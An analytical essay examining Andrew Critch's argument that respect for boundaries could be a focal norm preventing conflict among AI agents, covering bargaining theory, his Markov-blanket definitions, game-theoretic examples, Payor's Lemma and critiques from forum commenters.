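# Respect for boundaries as a Schelling point for avoiding conflict among AI agents

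## What does Critch claim, and how could boundaries prevent conflict?

The mathematician and AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argues that agents with very different goals can avoid conflict by respecting one another's boundaries. This means that an agent enters, takes from or alters the inside of another agent only with that agent's consent. Critch also argues that agents could come to share this norm without negotiating it, because each could work out separately that the others would find it the obvious rule. Game theorists call such an option a Schelling point. The proposal covers people, companies, states and even alien civilisations, but Critch has AI in mind throughout. Software agents that act for different owners may meet with no shared history and little chance to write a full agreement first.

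Critch holds a doctorate in mathematics from the University of California, Berkeley, heads the company Encultured AI and works about one day a week at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. He develops the idea in three texts on the discussion forum LessWrong. The *«Boundaries» Sequence*, which began in July 2022, aims to connect a missing idea in game theory to gaps in AI alignment, and those gaps to existential risk. *Acausal normalcy*, of 3 March 2023, extends the norm of respecting boundaries to civilisations that cannot communicate with or affect one another. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, of 28 February 2026, gives the longest argument that very different minds would converge on such norms.

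### Schelling points, boundaries and consent

A Schelling point, or focal point, is an option that people or agents choose without communicating, because each expects the others to find it the obvious choice. It is named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who described the effect in 1960. Critch's 2026 essay gives the example of two people who have agreed to meet in Paris the next day, in daylight, but have not chosen a place or time when the phone network and the internet go down across the city. Each knows that the other faces the same blackout, and knows that the other knows it. Critch guesses that most readers will pick the Eiffel Tower at noon. People pick the tower because they expect the other person to think of it first, not because it is an especially good place to meet.

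The guess is less reliable if one of the two has merely lost a bag with a phone and computer in it, because the other may still be sending messages and may not know they need to guess. It is more reliable if ten random strangers join in and everyone wants to end up with the largest group. A crowd's most common guess is easier to predict than one person's, and people who feel sure of the answer are more willing to walk there, which gives everyone else more reason to feel sure. But all of this depends on shared background, and someone who grew up in Paris might think first of the square in front of Notre-Dame.

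A norm can be a focal point, just as a landmark can. Two strangers who each have to guess which rules the other will keep are in a similar position to the two people in Paris. Critch proposes that "do not cross without consent" is a focal point for the strangers, as the Eiffel Tower is for the people in Paris.

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, uses "boundary" to mean a layer of some kind that separates a living system from its environment, physically or cognitively, and whose existence is not just a matter of the system's own opinion. Examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, the firewall around a local computer network and a national border. "Living system" is deliberately broader than "agent". For example, a country whose government is at odds with itself may not act like an agent, but it still has a border. A boundary can also bend, move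 and let things through. A later post in the sequence gives this informal notion a mathematical definition.

*Acausal normalcy* describes respecting a boundary as approaching it in ways that depend on the consent of whoever is on the other side. One norm based on this kind of respect is "You should get my consent before entering my home." Copying each season's fashions is a norm that doesn't involve respect for boundaries, and Critch suggests that this is why many people find it shallower. Agents can respect boundaries and still interact across them, as cells do when they feed through their membranes and states do when they trade across their borders. Consent does not make every action acceptable, however. If someone opens their mind to your influence, Critch thinks you should put true and helpful beliefs into it.

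### The bargaining argument

Part 1 frames its argument in terms of bargaining and starts from a weakness in game theory. To predict what players will do, theorists usually look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. But when the same players meet repeatedly, there are far too many equilibria. Results called folk theorems show that, if players care enough about the future, almost any division of the payoffs can be an equilibrium, as long as each player does better than the worst outcome the others could force on it. An equal split can be stable, and so can an arrangement in which one player takes most of the gain every round and punishes refusal. There are also many equilibria when players can talk and make commitments. According to Critch, this leaves theorists with little to predict or recommend.

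Bargaining theory tries to narrow the range of possible deals. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) considers two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences. Nash's solution starts from the disagreement point, the payoffs *d*₁ and *d*₂ that the two get if bargaining fails. Among the available deals, it picks the one whose payoffs *u*₁ and *u*₂ maximize the product (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂). Rival solutions use other rules, but the best known also start from a fixed disagreement point. They need it to serve as the zero point because utility, the number that represents how much an agent values an outcome, has no natural zero. The standard axioms let a theorist shift or stretch an agent's utility scale, much as one can switch between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

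In real disputes, that point moves. Suppose, in Critch's example, that someone makes an unacceptable threat against you during a business negotiation. You might then have the police arrest them, when otherwise you would have just gone home. How they fare outside the negotiation therefore depends on what they did during it. Nash recognized this difficulty within three years, and his *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats play a role.

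So the payoff from walking away from a negotiation stays fixed only if something protects it from what happens in the negotiation. For many people, their home provides that protection. Norms such as minding one's own business, not threatening attack and leaving people alone in their own houses give everyone a known fallback, "go home and do your own thing", which simplifies the bargains they make elsewhere.

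A respected boundary would do the same for agents in general. Critch proposes finding two parties' fallback by looking at what already protects them before they meet. A physically strong membrane is enough, since each organism can disengage and live on what it has inside. If the membrane is weak, a social convention may protect it. If there is no established convention, Critch asks whether the agents would have decided to respect each other's membranes from behind a veil of ignorance, before either knew which position it would occupy. If so, they may already share the convention without having discussed it.

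Critch presents this last part as research ideas, and the kinds of protection in it differ in strength. A wall protects an agent's fallback whatever the other side thinks, while a hypothetical agreement protects it only if the other side arrives at the same agreement by its own reasoning and then acts on it. Protection by hypothetical agreement therefore depends entirely on the claim that the norm is focal. Boundaries also fix only the point from which the agents bargain, so the agents still need Nash's rule, or some other, to reach a division.

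### Ten units between two agents

Suppose two agents can divide 10 units of some resource if they agree, and each values every unit equally. If talks fail, each is left with 2 units of its own. Nash's solution gives them 5 each because that split maximizes the product of their gains over what they would have without a deal. The product is 3 × 3 = 9, compared with 4 × 2 = 8 for a split of 6 to 4.

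Now suppose the first agent can raid the second if talks fail. The raid would gain the first agent nothing, so its fallback stays at 2, but the damage would lower the second agent's fallback to −2. The product is now highest at a split of 7 to 3, where it is 5 × 5 = 25. Being able to raid shifts 2 units from the second agent to the first, even though no raid takes place. In general, each unit of damage that one side can credibly threaten gains it half a unit in the deal.

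Both sides now have a reason to arm. Say that the means to raid cost 1 unit, which an agent pays from its own stock before the talks. If both arm, both fallbacks drop to −2, the split returns to 5 and 5, and each is down the price of its weapons. The payoffs, with the first agent's listed first, are these:

| | Second does not arm | Second arms |
|---|---|---|
| **First does not arm** | 5, 5 | 3, 6 |
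| **First arms** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The agents face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by arming whatever the other does, so both arm and end with 4 each instead of 5. If both can count on the boundary around each agent's home stock being respected, their fallbacks stay at 2 each no matter who owns weapons, so arming gains them nothing. The norm clearly benefits two agents who could each arm. But an agent that alone has the means to raid loses under it, because it gives up a 7 to 3 split in its favor for an even one.

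*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) models this pull toward arms in more detail. Two agents claim the same piece of land, and each splits its labour between guns and production. Guns raise an agent's chance of winning a fight, and so its payoff if talks fail, but they leave less labour to work the land. Both agents know beforehand which rule will divide the land if they settle. One rule gives them equal gains over what they would get by fighting. Another makes them give up equal amounts from the best deal each could hope for, and threats affect the outcome less. When the agents are evenly matched, the second rule leaves both better off, because guns do less to improve an agent's settlement and the agents build fewer of them. A norm against threats can thus save resources even when nobody fights. When the agents are very unequal,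 or the land matters little, no single rule is best for both.

*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* extends this work to a setting where the two sides can also trade. In that setting, Nash's solution always leads to some arming. At least one of the other rules can support peace without arms if the gains from trade are large, but the agents arm under every rule if the gains are small enough.

These results support Critch's argument by confirming that agents waste less when threats count for less, but they also show a limit to it. In the model of Anbarci and colleagues, each agent has some land and labour that nobody can seize, yet the two still arm themselves to compete for land that neither securely holds. Respect for existing boundaries would protect what is inside them, but it would not by itself settle how agents should share what lies outside all of them. That may be most of what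 AI systems or states have to quarrel about when they are expanding into new territory.

### Replies to Part 1

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, liked Critch's post but objected to its claim that most formal descriptions of living rational agents leave out the fact that living systems need and maintain boundaries. Kulveit pointed to the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, who have written dozens or hundreds of papers on this. Friston's theory, active inference, describes an organism as something that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings by predicting what it will sense and acting to make the predictions come true. Kulveit also named the field of autopoiesis, the study of how living systems continually produce themselves. Critch accepted the references and narrowed the claim to economics and game theory, saying that these ideas had not adequately reached those fields and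 that the post was not about "concepts missing from the mind of all of humanity". That seems a fair answer, and Kulveit had already granted that economists and game theorists seldom think this way. Part 1 therefore borrows the notion of boundaries, and its new contribution is to use them to fix the disagreement point.

The 2023 forum post *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbitrary coordination norms* tried to connect the two literatures. Its main example is a poker player who pretends to match a bet to learn something from the others' reactions. If the table tolerates this, honest players leave for a table that does not. The post argues that groups that respect boundaries therefore win out over groups that do not. The example works because the players can leave. Their ability to leave is a protected fallback of the kind Critch's argument is meant to explain, so the example cannot show how agents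 would come to have one.

Another exchange concerned the "coco" (cooperative-competitive) solution, which doesn't use a fixed disagreement point. It splits the best joint total evenly, then shifts some of it toward whichever side would do better in a pure contest. Critch had noted that it requires utility that agents can transfer to one another. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that money or something like it is enough, provided the stakes are small enough for each agent to value every unit about equally. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also works on AI risk, answered that the stakes are not small in the games that matter most, such as superintelligences deciding what to do with the resources of the cosmos. Wentworth guessed that weaker conditions might be enough, but had not checked. Even where the coco solution applies, it is a poor substitute for a boundary, because in the ten-unit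 example it also gives the raider 7 and the victim 3, so agents still have a reason to arm.

Vladimir Nesov, a long-standing contributor to the forum, built on Critch's remark that one party can control the other's payoff outside the negotiation. He suggested that the parties can then bargain over these fallbacks too, so an apparently single negotiation is really a hierarchy of them. Each bargain has to leave the agents' boundaries intact. If it cannot, the encounter moves a step from trade toward conflict, and the parties may try again from "tighter less comfortable boundaries". For example, two states that fail to agree on trade might bargain over a blockade and, if that fails, over a strip of occupied land, with less left secure each time. Nesov thought this might continue until the agents could no longer judge how good or bad an outcome was, and he did not claim to know what happens after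 that.

This is a sketch in a comment, without a model, but it fits war better than a single fixed fallback does. Critch too describes wars as violations of existing boundaries, or threats to violate them, combined with a struggle over where the new ones will be. The sketch also makes the protection from boundaries look more fragile, because agents that can foresee later rounds will bargain in the first one with those rounds in mind. In the ten-unit example, the first agent got its 7 units without breaking off talks, because both sides knew what would follow if the talks failed. An outer boundary therefore keeps the disagreement point fixed only if both parties expect the boundary to hold after talks have failed, which is also when the stronger party has the most to gain by crossing it.

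## Can agents agree on where a boundary lies?

Two agents can both follow the rule "do not cross without consent" and still come into conflict if they draw the line in different places. For the norm to be focal, strangers must be able to recognise what it covers. Critch argues that they can do so without knowing each other's preferences. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), the mathematical post in the sequence, defines boundaries in terms of information and cause and effect. Critch hypothesises that very different agents are more likely to agree on preferences that can be stated in such general terms than on more idiosyncratic ones.

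### Viscera, boundary and environment

Part 3a models the world as a series of states, one for each tick of a clock, in which the next state depends only on the present one. A state includes every detail of the world, and Critch sorts these details into four parts:

- *V*, the viscera, is the inside of the system.
- *A*, the active boundary, is the part of the boundary that the viscera mostly control. It carries the system's actions.
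- *P*, the passive boundary, is the part that the environment mostly controls. It carries the system's perceptions.
- *E*, the environment, is everything else.

For a software agent, *V* might be its program and private memory, *P* the messages it receives and *A* the messages it sends. The parts don't have to be separate regions of space.

If the boundary is perfect, the environment affects the inside only through *P*, and the inside affects the environment only through *A*. Statisticians call a set of variables that separates two others in this way a Markov blanket. Once you know the state of the blanket, you can't learn anything more about the inside by observing the outside. Critch calls his version an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is directed because influence enters and leaves through separate channels, and approximate because some influence bypasses those channels in real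 boundaries.

Critch measures the inward leak, or infiltration, in bits:

Infiltration = Agg *I*( (*V*ₜ₊₁, *A*ₜ₊₁) ; *E*ₜ | *V*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ )

Here *I*(*X*; *Y* | *Z*) is conditional mutual information, the number of bits you learn about *X* from *Y* when you already know *Z*. "Agg" combines the values for all the time steps, for example by taking their average or maximum. Infiltration is how much better you could predict a system's viscera (its inside) and actions at the next step if you knew the current state of the environment as well as the system's current viscera, actions and perceptions. In the other direction, exfiltration is how much better you could predict the next perceptions and environment if you knew the current viscera as well as the current actions, perceptions and environment. It would be high if a spy copied an agent's private memory without the agent sending anything.

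A boundary alone doesn't make something a living system. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets*, a post from an AI safety training programme, points out that a rock also has a clear boundary, which usually lasts longer than an animal's. A commenter replied that a hammer destroys the rock, while an injured person acts on the world to stay intact. Critch's definition includes a similar condition. The system must follow a decision rule that takes the current *V*, *A* and *P* and gives probabilities for *V* and *A* at the next step. Its decisions must also help to keep that rule an accurate description of the system. The rule can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero, because it leaves out any direct effect of the environment. The rule is accurate if it predicts what the system will do, even if the system decides badly.

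### Bits do not measure harm

Suppose the environment contains a bit set by a fresh coin toss at each step, independent of the system's own state. An intruder copies this bit into a memory cell in the viscera at every step. Anyone who knows the bit can predict the cell perfectly instead of guessing, so infiltration is 1 bit per step.

A second intruder copies the bit only 10% of the time and otherwise leaves an independent random bit in the cell. Both the choice and the replacement bit are generated randomly during the step, and nobody observes whether the intruder copied the bit. The cell now matches the environment's bit with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. A coin that lands heads 55% of the time has about 0.993 bits of uncertainty, so infiltration is 1 − 0.993, or about 0.007 bits.

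Both intruders overwrite the cell at every step, so the owner loses its contents, yet the first intruder scores about 140 times as high as the second. If the system recorded which steps were copies, the second intruder's score would rise to 0.1 bits with no change in the damage. An intruder who sets the cell to zero at every step scores nothing, because the result does not vary with anything in the environment. But a radio broadcast that faintly disturbs the electrons in your body may carry many bits into it and do no harm. Infiltration also excludes whatever enters through *P*, so a lie can score zero even if it ruins its victim.

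Critch uses infiltration to measure how well a boundary separates two sides, not how wrong it is to cross it. But a norm against crossing needs some threshold, since every real boundary leaks. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a forum dialogue with the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple (davidad), asked how much of a toxin you can give someone before you violate their boundary. The carbon dioxide in your breath is presumably fine, and a little alcohol perhaps is too, but the commenter could not think of a universal rule. Counting molecules or bits won't provide one, because the answer depends on what the substance does to the person and whether they mind.

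### Crossings and violations

Critch uses the example of two paramecia (single-celled organisms), Alex and Bailey, to distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. Alex's decision rule leads it to open its boundary to exchange DNA with Bailey. If Alex leaves Bailey's decision rule running, and that rule leads Bailey to open its boundary too, DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. If Alex forced its way in, the same DNA might end up in the same place, but Bailey's decision rule would have played no part in letting it in.

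This gives consent a meaning for organisms that cannot speak or hold opinions. It also explains why counting bits isn't enough, since a surgeon's scalpel and an attacker's knife can cause the same infiltration. In the dialogue, Davidad gives the example of an AI system that protects boundaries without understanding consent, and so might stop a surgeon from cutting out a tumour that the patient wants removed. Davidad thought that Critch's full vision of "boundary protocols", procedures for opening and crossing boundaries, would be better than protecting boundaries alone, but did not see how to work out the mathematics.

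Manipulation is a difficulty for any such mathematics. Suppose Alex releases a chemical that makes Bailey open up. Bailey's decision rule is still responding to perceptions as it always does, so by the test above there is no violation. Whether that is right seems to depend on whether the chemical is more like an invitation or more like a drug. To tell which, an observer would need to know a good deal about how Bailey normally decides and how opening up affects Bailey. So even if strangers can locate a boundary without knowing anyone's preferences, they may need to know something very close to preferences to judge whether a crossing respected it.

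### Actions, perceptions and clocks

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who had developed a related way of separating agents from their environments, called Part 3a his favourite thing on LessWrong in the past year, but he thought its split of the boundary into active and passive parts was wrong. He suggested defining the active part as the smallest part of the boundary that contains all the information flowing from the viscera, and the passive part as the smallest that contains all the information flowing from the environment. Under these definitions, the two parts could overlap.

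Critch replied that his definition already lets each part be a little of both, since it asks only which side *mostly* controls a feature. He proposed deciding this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result among its contributors. Garrabrant admitted that he had been responding to an old draft, but he still found it unrealistic to put every feature in exactly one part, because some features seem to be under the control of both sides or neither. A document that two agents edit together is one example. Which part a feature belongs to matters for the norm because influence through *P* is ordinary perception, whereas influence on *A* that bypasses *P* counts as infiltration. If one agent treats the shared document as the other's input and the other treats it as its own action, they will disagree about whether an edit was an intrusion.

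Garrabrant also objected to the model's use of a single clock for the whole world, which davidad later agreed is "clearly inadequate". Davidad prefers to record only which events could have affected which others. That would suit AI agents running on different machines, which may have no common clock. The change looks more like a repair to the model than a reason to abandon it.

### Boundaries that move

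Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, raised a more basic objection in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023), which he credited to Sam Eisenstat. It starts from a causal graph of the physical world, with a node for what is happening at each place and time. A Markov blanket is a set of nodes that separates one part of the graph from the rest. This works for an agent that sits still or moves along a predictable path. But suppose an agent goes left if it hears a noise and right if it does not. Any set of nodes chosen in advance will either miss the agent in some histories or enclose places where it never went. Finding out which way the agent went does not help, because a blanket is a property of the model before anyone fills in the values. You could instead represent the agent by a single node wherever it goes, but you would have to identify the agent first, so you wouldn't need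 a blanket to find it.

Wentworth replied that this notion of a blanket was too narrow, because a blanket can be any random variable that makes the inside and outside independent, not just a fixed set of nodes. The temperature of an agent's skin, for example, is a valid variable even though the skin moves. Demski added a note to his post saying that the argument had unnecessarily assumed that the blanket must relate neatly to a causal model.

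He also pointed out that the reply makes it hard to say which variables in the blanket are inputs and which are outputs, because they no longer come from a causal graph. Critch's definition needs that distinction. Another commenter suggested building a simpler causal model on top of the physical one, with rules that match interventions in one to interventions in the other. That might restore the distinction, but nobody in the thread worked it out. Wentworth's reply is enough to show that the objection doesn't prove agent boundaries can't be Markov blankets, but it leaves open how one agent would find another's boundary. As Demski noted, you can know that skin temperature and lighting form part of a blanket without knowing where the skin is.

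*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues, makes a related criticism of Friston's active inference. Markov blankets began as a tool for reasoning about models, and the paper argues that Friston's followers confuse this use with marking the physical edge of an agent. A blanket in a model shows where an agent ends only if there is a good reason to divide the world into the model's variables.

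### Searching for boundaries in data

Researchers have since written programs that look for boundaries without being given the agents' locations. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) presents an algorithm that labels each small piece of a system as object, boundary or environment and lets the labels change over time. In a simulated burning fuse, it usually labelled the moving flame as the object and followed it until it went out, although no part of the fuse stays in the flame for long. So moving blankets are possible in practice, at least in toy systems.

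But Beck and Ramstead also point out that blankets are far too common to be enough to identify objects. Every element of a system has one at every moment, and the number of possible blankets grows explosively with the size of the system. They therefore also use simplicity, preferring the division that gives the most compact description of the whole system's behavior. Even then, the answer can vary. Their algorithm often found one of two solutions for Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which hanging balls knock against one another. In the more common solution, the moving balls are the object and the still ones are the environment. In the other, the still balls are the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. People naturally see the toy in both ways. Two agents trying to coordinate could settle on whichever division scores better, but only if they have similar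 data and score simplicity in the same way.

Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, tried a method closer to Critch's. He simulated simple agents in a shared environment and recorded all their variables without labels. His program grouped variables that carried information about one another, then checked whether each group had a boundary that leaked only a little. When agents shared resources or interacted in other ways, the program soon merged them into one. It also counted agents that behaved identically as a single agent, even if they were far apart, like solar panels responding to the same sun.

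These are early results from one program, and Zarncke says it can't yet find agents in real-world data. They still pose a difficulty for Critch's proposal, because agents need a norm about boundaries mainly when they interact, and that is when the program could no longer locate the boundary between them. Many AI agents are also copies of the same model that respond to the same inputs. Wei Dai, another contributor to the forum, has used an example about coding agents to raise the same question of where one agent ends.

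### Which histories count?

Mutual information depends on a probability distribution, which in Critch's formula covers complete histories of the world. Dalcy, another forum contributor, objected that the choice of distribution can determine which boundaries the formula finds. Dalcy's example comes from Lenia, a family of simulated worlds in which smooth patterns glide about like simple creatures. If the distribution includes only histories in which a glider drifts through empty space, the world is so simple that many arbitrary ways of dividing it would show little infiltration or exfiltration. If it also includes histories in which the glider meets bullets and other patterns, those arbitrary divisions should no longer qualify as boundaries, while the glider's own boundary still should. But someone has to choose which dangers to include and how likely each one is.

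To fix this, Dalcy proposes starting from the stable mechanisms of the world, such as a gun that fires in random directions, and intervening on them to find boundaries. DeepMind (2022) had proposed a method of this kind for finding agents, which it defined as systems that adapt their behaviour when the effects of their actions change. Interventions would also expose the intruder who sets the memory cell to zero at every step. Infiltration is zero in that case, but blocking the intruder lets the cell keep its contents.

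This correction to the definition seems right, but it makes the norm harder to follow. Agents with different experience will expect different dangers, so they may measure the same boundary differently. They could settle the matter by experiment, as Zarncke notes people often do when they prod something to see whether it moves away. But an agent that prods a stranger to find its boundary may cross it.

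### Are boundaries easier to see than preferences?

In the next post of the sequence, Critch argues that boundaries are more objective than preferences because observers can often detect boundaries by counting bits of mutual information, but can only infer preferences from behaviour. A commenter objected that preferences are also part of the world and can be entirely visible, as when you read a program's source code, but granted that they are usually hidden, especially in humans. Hidden preferences are probably inside a boundary, which makes the boundary easier to detect than the preferences.

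That concession supports Critch for ordinary cases, since you can see a stranger's skin or a locked door without knowing what the stranger wants. It does not support the claim about counting bits, because the formula for infiltration requires the observer to know *V*, the complete state of the inside, and anyone who knew that could in principle work out the preferences too. Zarncke says his own method also fails without enough detail about an agent's internals, and that agents may have reasons to hide them.

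In practice, then, agents would have to rely on outward signs of a boundary, such as walls, membranes, passwords and access permissions. These signs can still serve as a focal point, which only has to be obvious. Software has an advantage because its permissions often specify who may read or change what. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) compares read and write privileges on a computer to an agent's unique ability to observe some things and control others.

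However, people set up permissions too, and one reader of Part 3a thought this was true of boundaries in general. On this view, boundaries come from coordination, and people have found them so useful that they now mistake them for ends in themselves. The reader compared this to people who like driving so much that they never get out of their cars. A baby starts without a boundary of its own and gradually acquires one, and a dying person may lose theirs over years. Two people locked in a tiny closet can't keep any personal space, but they still have to get along. The reader would therefore ask which boundaries work best for the people and purposes at hand, instead of starting from fixed ones.

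Another reader answered that personal space isn't a boundary in the intended sense, because nobody sets real boundaries. This addresses the closet case but not the baby case, and it fits badly with Critch's own examples, which include fences and national borders. A commenter on the dialogue with davidad argued more moderately that some boundaries, such as those of property and local communities, vary with law and custom, so somebody has to choose among several reasonable ones.

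When custom sets a boundary, strangers must share that custom before they can tell what to respect, so respect for boundaries cannot be the first thing they agree on. Critch's claim is strongest where a physical or technical barrier already exists and both sides can see what it encloses. Two AI systems that have never met could probably each work out that they should not write to the other's private memory. They would have much less to guide them if they disagreed about a file that both had been editing.

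## Why would very different agents settle on this norm?

Two agents that can both see a boundary still need a reason to respect it. Critch offers his first near the end of Part 3a, calling it "speculation, but I think there's a theorem here". He hypothesises that when living systems of almost any kind form colonies, standard ways of respecting boundaries tend to form too, because agents can state this norm in the general terms of information and causation. His human example is the Belmont Report, a US statement of research ethics. The report makes respect for people's autonomy one of the main rules for how the scientific establishment, which Critch thinks of as a kind of superhuman intelligence, may treat its human subjects.

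But an agent can state the rule "cross every boundary you find" in the same terms. Shared concepts may explain why strangers would all think of boundaries, but not why they would choose to respect them.

### Two conventions that both prevent fights

The Hawk–Dove game, a standard model from biology that Critch does not use here, has the same gap. Two animals, each acting as a Hawk or a Dove, meet over a prize worth 2. If a Hawk meets a Dove, the Dove gives way, so the Hawk gets 2 and the Dove gets 0. Two Doves share the prize and get 1 each. Two Hawks fight, and each is equally likely to win the prize or to suffer an injury worth −6, so each expects (2 − 6)/2 = −2.

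If nothing tells the animals apart, the population settles at playing Hawk one third of the time. A Hawk then averages ⅓ × (−2) + ⅔ × 2 = 2/3, and a Dove averages ⅔ × 1 = 2/3, so neither gains by switching. One meeting in nine ends in a fight, and the injuries lower the animals' average from 1 to 2/3.

Suppose one of the two always arrives first, and everyone follows the rule "the possessor keeps it". Nobody fights, and an animal that is the possessor half the time averages 1. The rule is also stable, because an intruder that fights expects −2 instead of 0, and a possessor that offers to share gets 1 instead of 2. But the opposite rule, "the intruder takes it", also gives an average of 1 and is stable for the same reasons. Stability alone therefore can't explain why agents would respect possession.

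In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker showed that animals can settle a contest by a difference such as which one arrived first, even if that difference doesn't affect which would win a fight. In *A Positive Account of Property Rights* (1994), the economist David Friedman gave a related account of human property, in which rights are Schelling points that can hold without moral or legal support. On either account, something has to make one convention stand out.

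Investment could give agents a reason to prefer "the possessor keeps it" to "the intruder takes it". Suppose the possessor can invest 0.5 before the meeting to raise the value of the prize from 2 to 4. Under the first rule, possessors invest and end up with 3.5, so the average across the two roles rises to 1.75. Under the second, possessors don't invest because the intruder would get the improved prize, and the average stays at 1. Agents choosing between the rules in advance would therefore have good reason to pick the first. Agents already following the second could still be stuck with it, because a possessor that alone refused to give way would face an intruder ready to fight.

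### Learning from repeated encounters

In *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbitrary coordination norms*, Jonas Hallgren argues that repeated play favours respect for boundaries. In an example he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, someone selling a used computer hopes for $500 to $800 and the buyer will pay $400 to $600, so they might agree on $550. If the buyer can tell that the seller is delighted with an offer, the buyer can push the price lower. People therefore have a reason to keep their thinking private. Hallgren argues that when others respect such boundaries, people can safely assume more about the world, including how those around them will behave. He likens this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma with many players.

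Suppose two players each get 2 points a round when they respect each other's boundaries and 1 when both violate them, while a lone violator gets 3 and the victim gets 0. If victims leave after one bad round, and only other violators will then play with the offender, the offender gets 3 + 9 × 1 = 12 points over ten rounds. Two players who respect each other's boundaries get 20 each. But if the victim can neither leave nor retaliate, the violator gets 30. This argument for respecting boundaries therefore works only when victims have somewhere else to go or can retaliate.

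Predictability also favours whichever rule people already expect. Poker players accept bluffing, which is deception for gain, yet object to a player who pretends to match a bet. But a game where everyone expected fake bets would be predictable too. Hallgren's argument gives agents a reason to follow their own group's customs, but outsiders might not guess what those customs are.

### Agreement without contact

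Agents that never meet can't settle on a norm through repeated interaction. *Acausal normalcy* discusses an extreme case, civilisations that can't send each other a signal. In the usual story, they reach a bargain by simulation: humanity simulates an alien civilisation, which is simulating humanity, and so on. Humanity then makes some beautiful paperclips, because the aliens value them, and the aliens give some animals happy lives in return. Critch thinks reasoning about the other side would be far more efficient than simulating it, because an argument can refer to itself without going on for ever.

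He bases this on Payor's Lemma, a result in logic by James Payor, who describes the underlying idea as "cooperate when you can prove your opponents would cooperate if you did". Critch explains the proof in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023). Let *x* mean "everyone in the group cooperates", and let □*x* mean that the group can prove *x*. Call the group trustworthy if □*x* → *x*, so that a proof that it will cooperate is enough to make it cooperate. The lemma assumes that the group provably cooperates if it can prove that it is trustworthy, or in symbols □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. It concludes that the group does cooperate:

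1. If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy, since "if □*x*, then *x*" is true whenever *x* is true.
2. So if the group can prove that it cooperates, it can prove that it is trustworthy.
3. By assumption, if it can prove that it is trustworthy, it cooperates.
4. Together, steps 2 and 3 show that if the group can prove that it cooperates, it does. It is therefore trustworthy.
5. Since step 4 has a proof, the group can prove that it is trustworthy.
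6. By the assumption again, the group cooperates.

In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Critch applies the lemma to three agents that each check whether the group is trustworthy before cooperating. By his count, the proof takes about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for the older method, which relies on Löb's theorem. The strategy does not leave an agent open to exploitation, because the agent cooperates only if it can verify that the group is trustworthy.

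Critch suggests that civilisations can settle on norms in a similar way. A civilisation supports a norm if it finds that the norm would still have support after everyone reflected on whether to support it. He considers moral philosophy a rough version of this process. Common norms then become focal points for what agents ought to do, which makes those norms even more common.

The lemma doesn't determine which norm agents adopt. The six steps would still hold if *x* meant "everyone gives way to intruders". Demski's *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) points out that Critch's strategy is for a known game in which "cooperation" is already defined. Demski was not yet sure how to turn it into a general way of making decisions. A commenter added that being willing to do *x* because you believe it will happen is harmful fatalism if *x* is bad. Agents would therefore need some other reason to choose respect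 for boundaries before the lemma could help them agree on it.

Critch thinks boundaries are fundamental to how moral beings exist and function, so such beings would probably agree to respect them. He also thinks that most species exist because they want to, and would not agree to rules against their own existence. On this view, aliens should get humanity's consent before visiting Earth, and distant civilisations should get it before filling our surroundings with copies of themselves. But *Acausal normalcy* offers boundary norms as likely candidates and leaves a full argument for later.

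A critical review posted under the essay accepts that distant civilisations would cooperate mostly by abstract reasoning. The reviewer finds a central role for boundaries "somewhat plausible but far from clear", because Critch has produced few convincing mathematical models of it. The reviewer adds that, for all we know, most civilisations hate logarithmic spirals and share a norm against them. The reviewer also rejects logical proof as the right model of this reasoning, because searching for proofs is intractable and nobody knows how to extend the proof-based results far beyond simple versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

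Those criticisms seem right. The proof is only six lines long, but an agent still has to establish that every other member meets the proof's assumption. AI agents that can read one another's code might be able to do this, but no agent can read the code of a civilisation beyond all contact. Real agents would also have to reason with probabilities instead of certainties. Demski proved a probabilistic version of the lemma in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023), but was not yet convinced that its assumptions were reasonable.

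Readers made a similar complaint about the «Boundaries» sequence in a forum discussion that year. One defender, who had called Critch's arguments compelling, conceded on reflection that it mostly lays out a way of thinking, in the hope that the examples will resonate. But the reader would still be very surprised if aliens developed a theory of coordination that did not at least consider boundaries.

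### "Stealing is bad" in five steps

Critch gives an explicit argument in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*. He imagines asking a maximally diverse population of intelligent beings a moral question. They share no history, but they all come from successful civilisations and know that everyone is trying to give the same answer. Each must answer "good" or "bad", and he calls the most common answer the cosmic Schelling answer. "Stealing is bad" means only that stealing counts against an action, other things being equal, so it does not rule out stealing in an emergency.

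Critch's example of stealing comes directly from his work on boundaries. He told a commenter that he had noticed norms of respecting boundaries wherever agents persist, "almost tautologically", and had then looked for an English word for taking something out of another agent's boundary. He defines stealing as violating an agent's resource boundaries without permission, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what.

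It is easy to argue that "stealing is bad" because anything with internal structure needs some of that structure to stay stable in order to function. The chemical pathways in a cell must not interfere with one another too much, and computer programs crash if they ignore one another's memory allocations. The norm is also scale-invariant, meaning that individuals, groups, and groups of groups can all apply it among themselves. Critch expects such norms to help civilisations grow, so that a larger share of the population comes from civilisations that have them.

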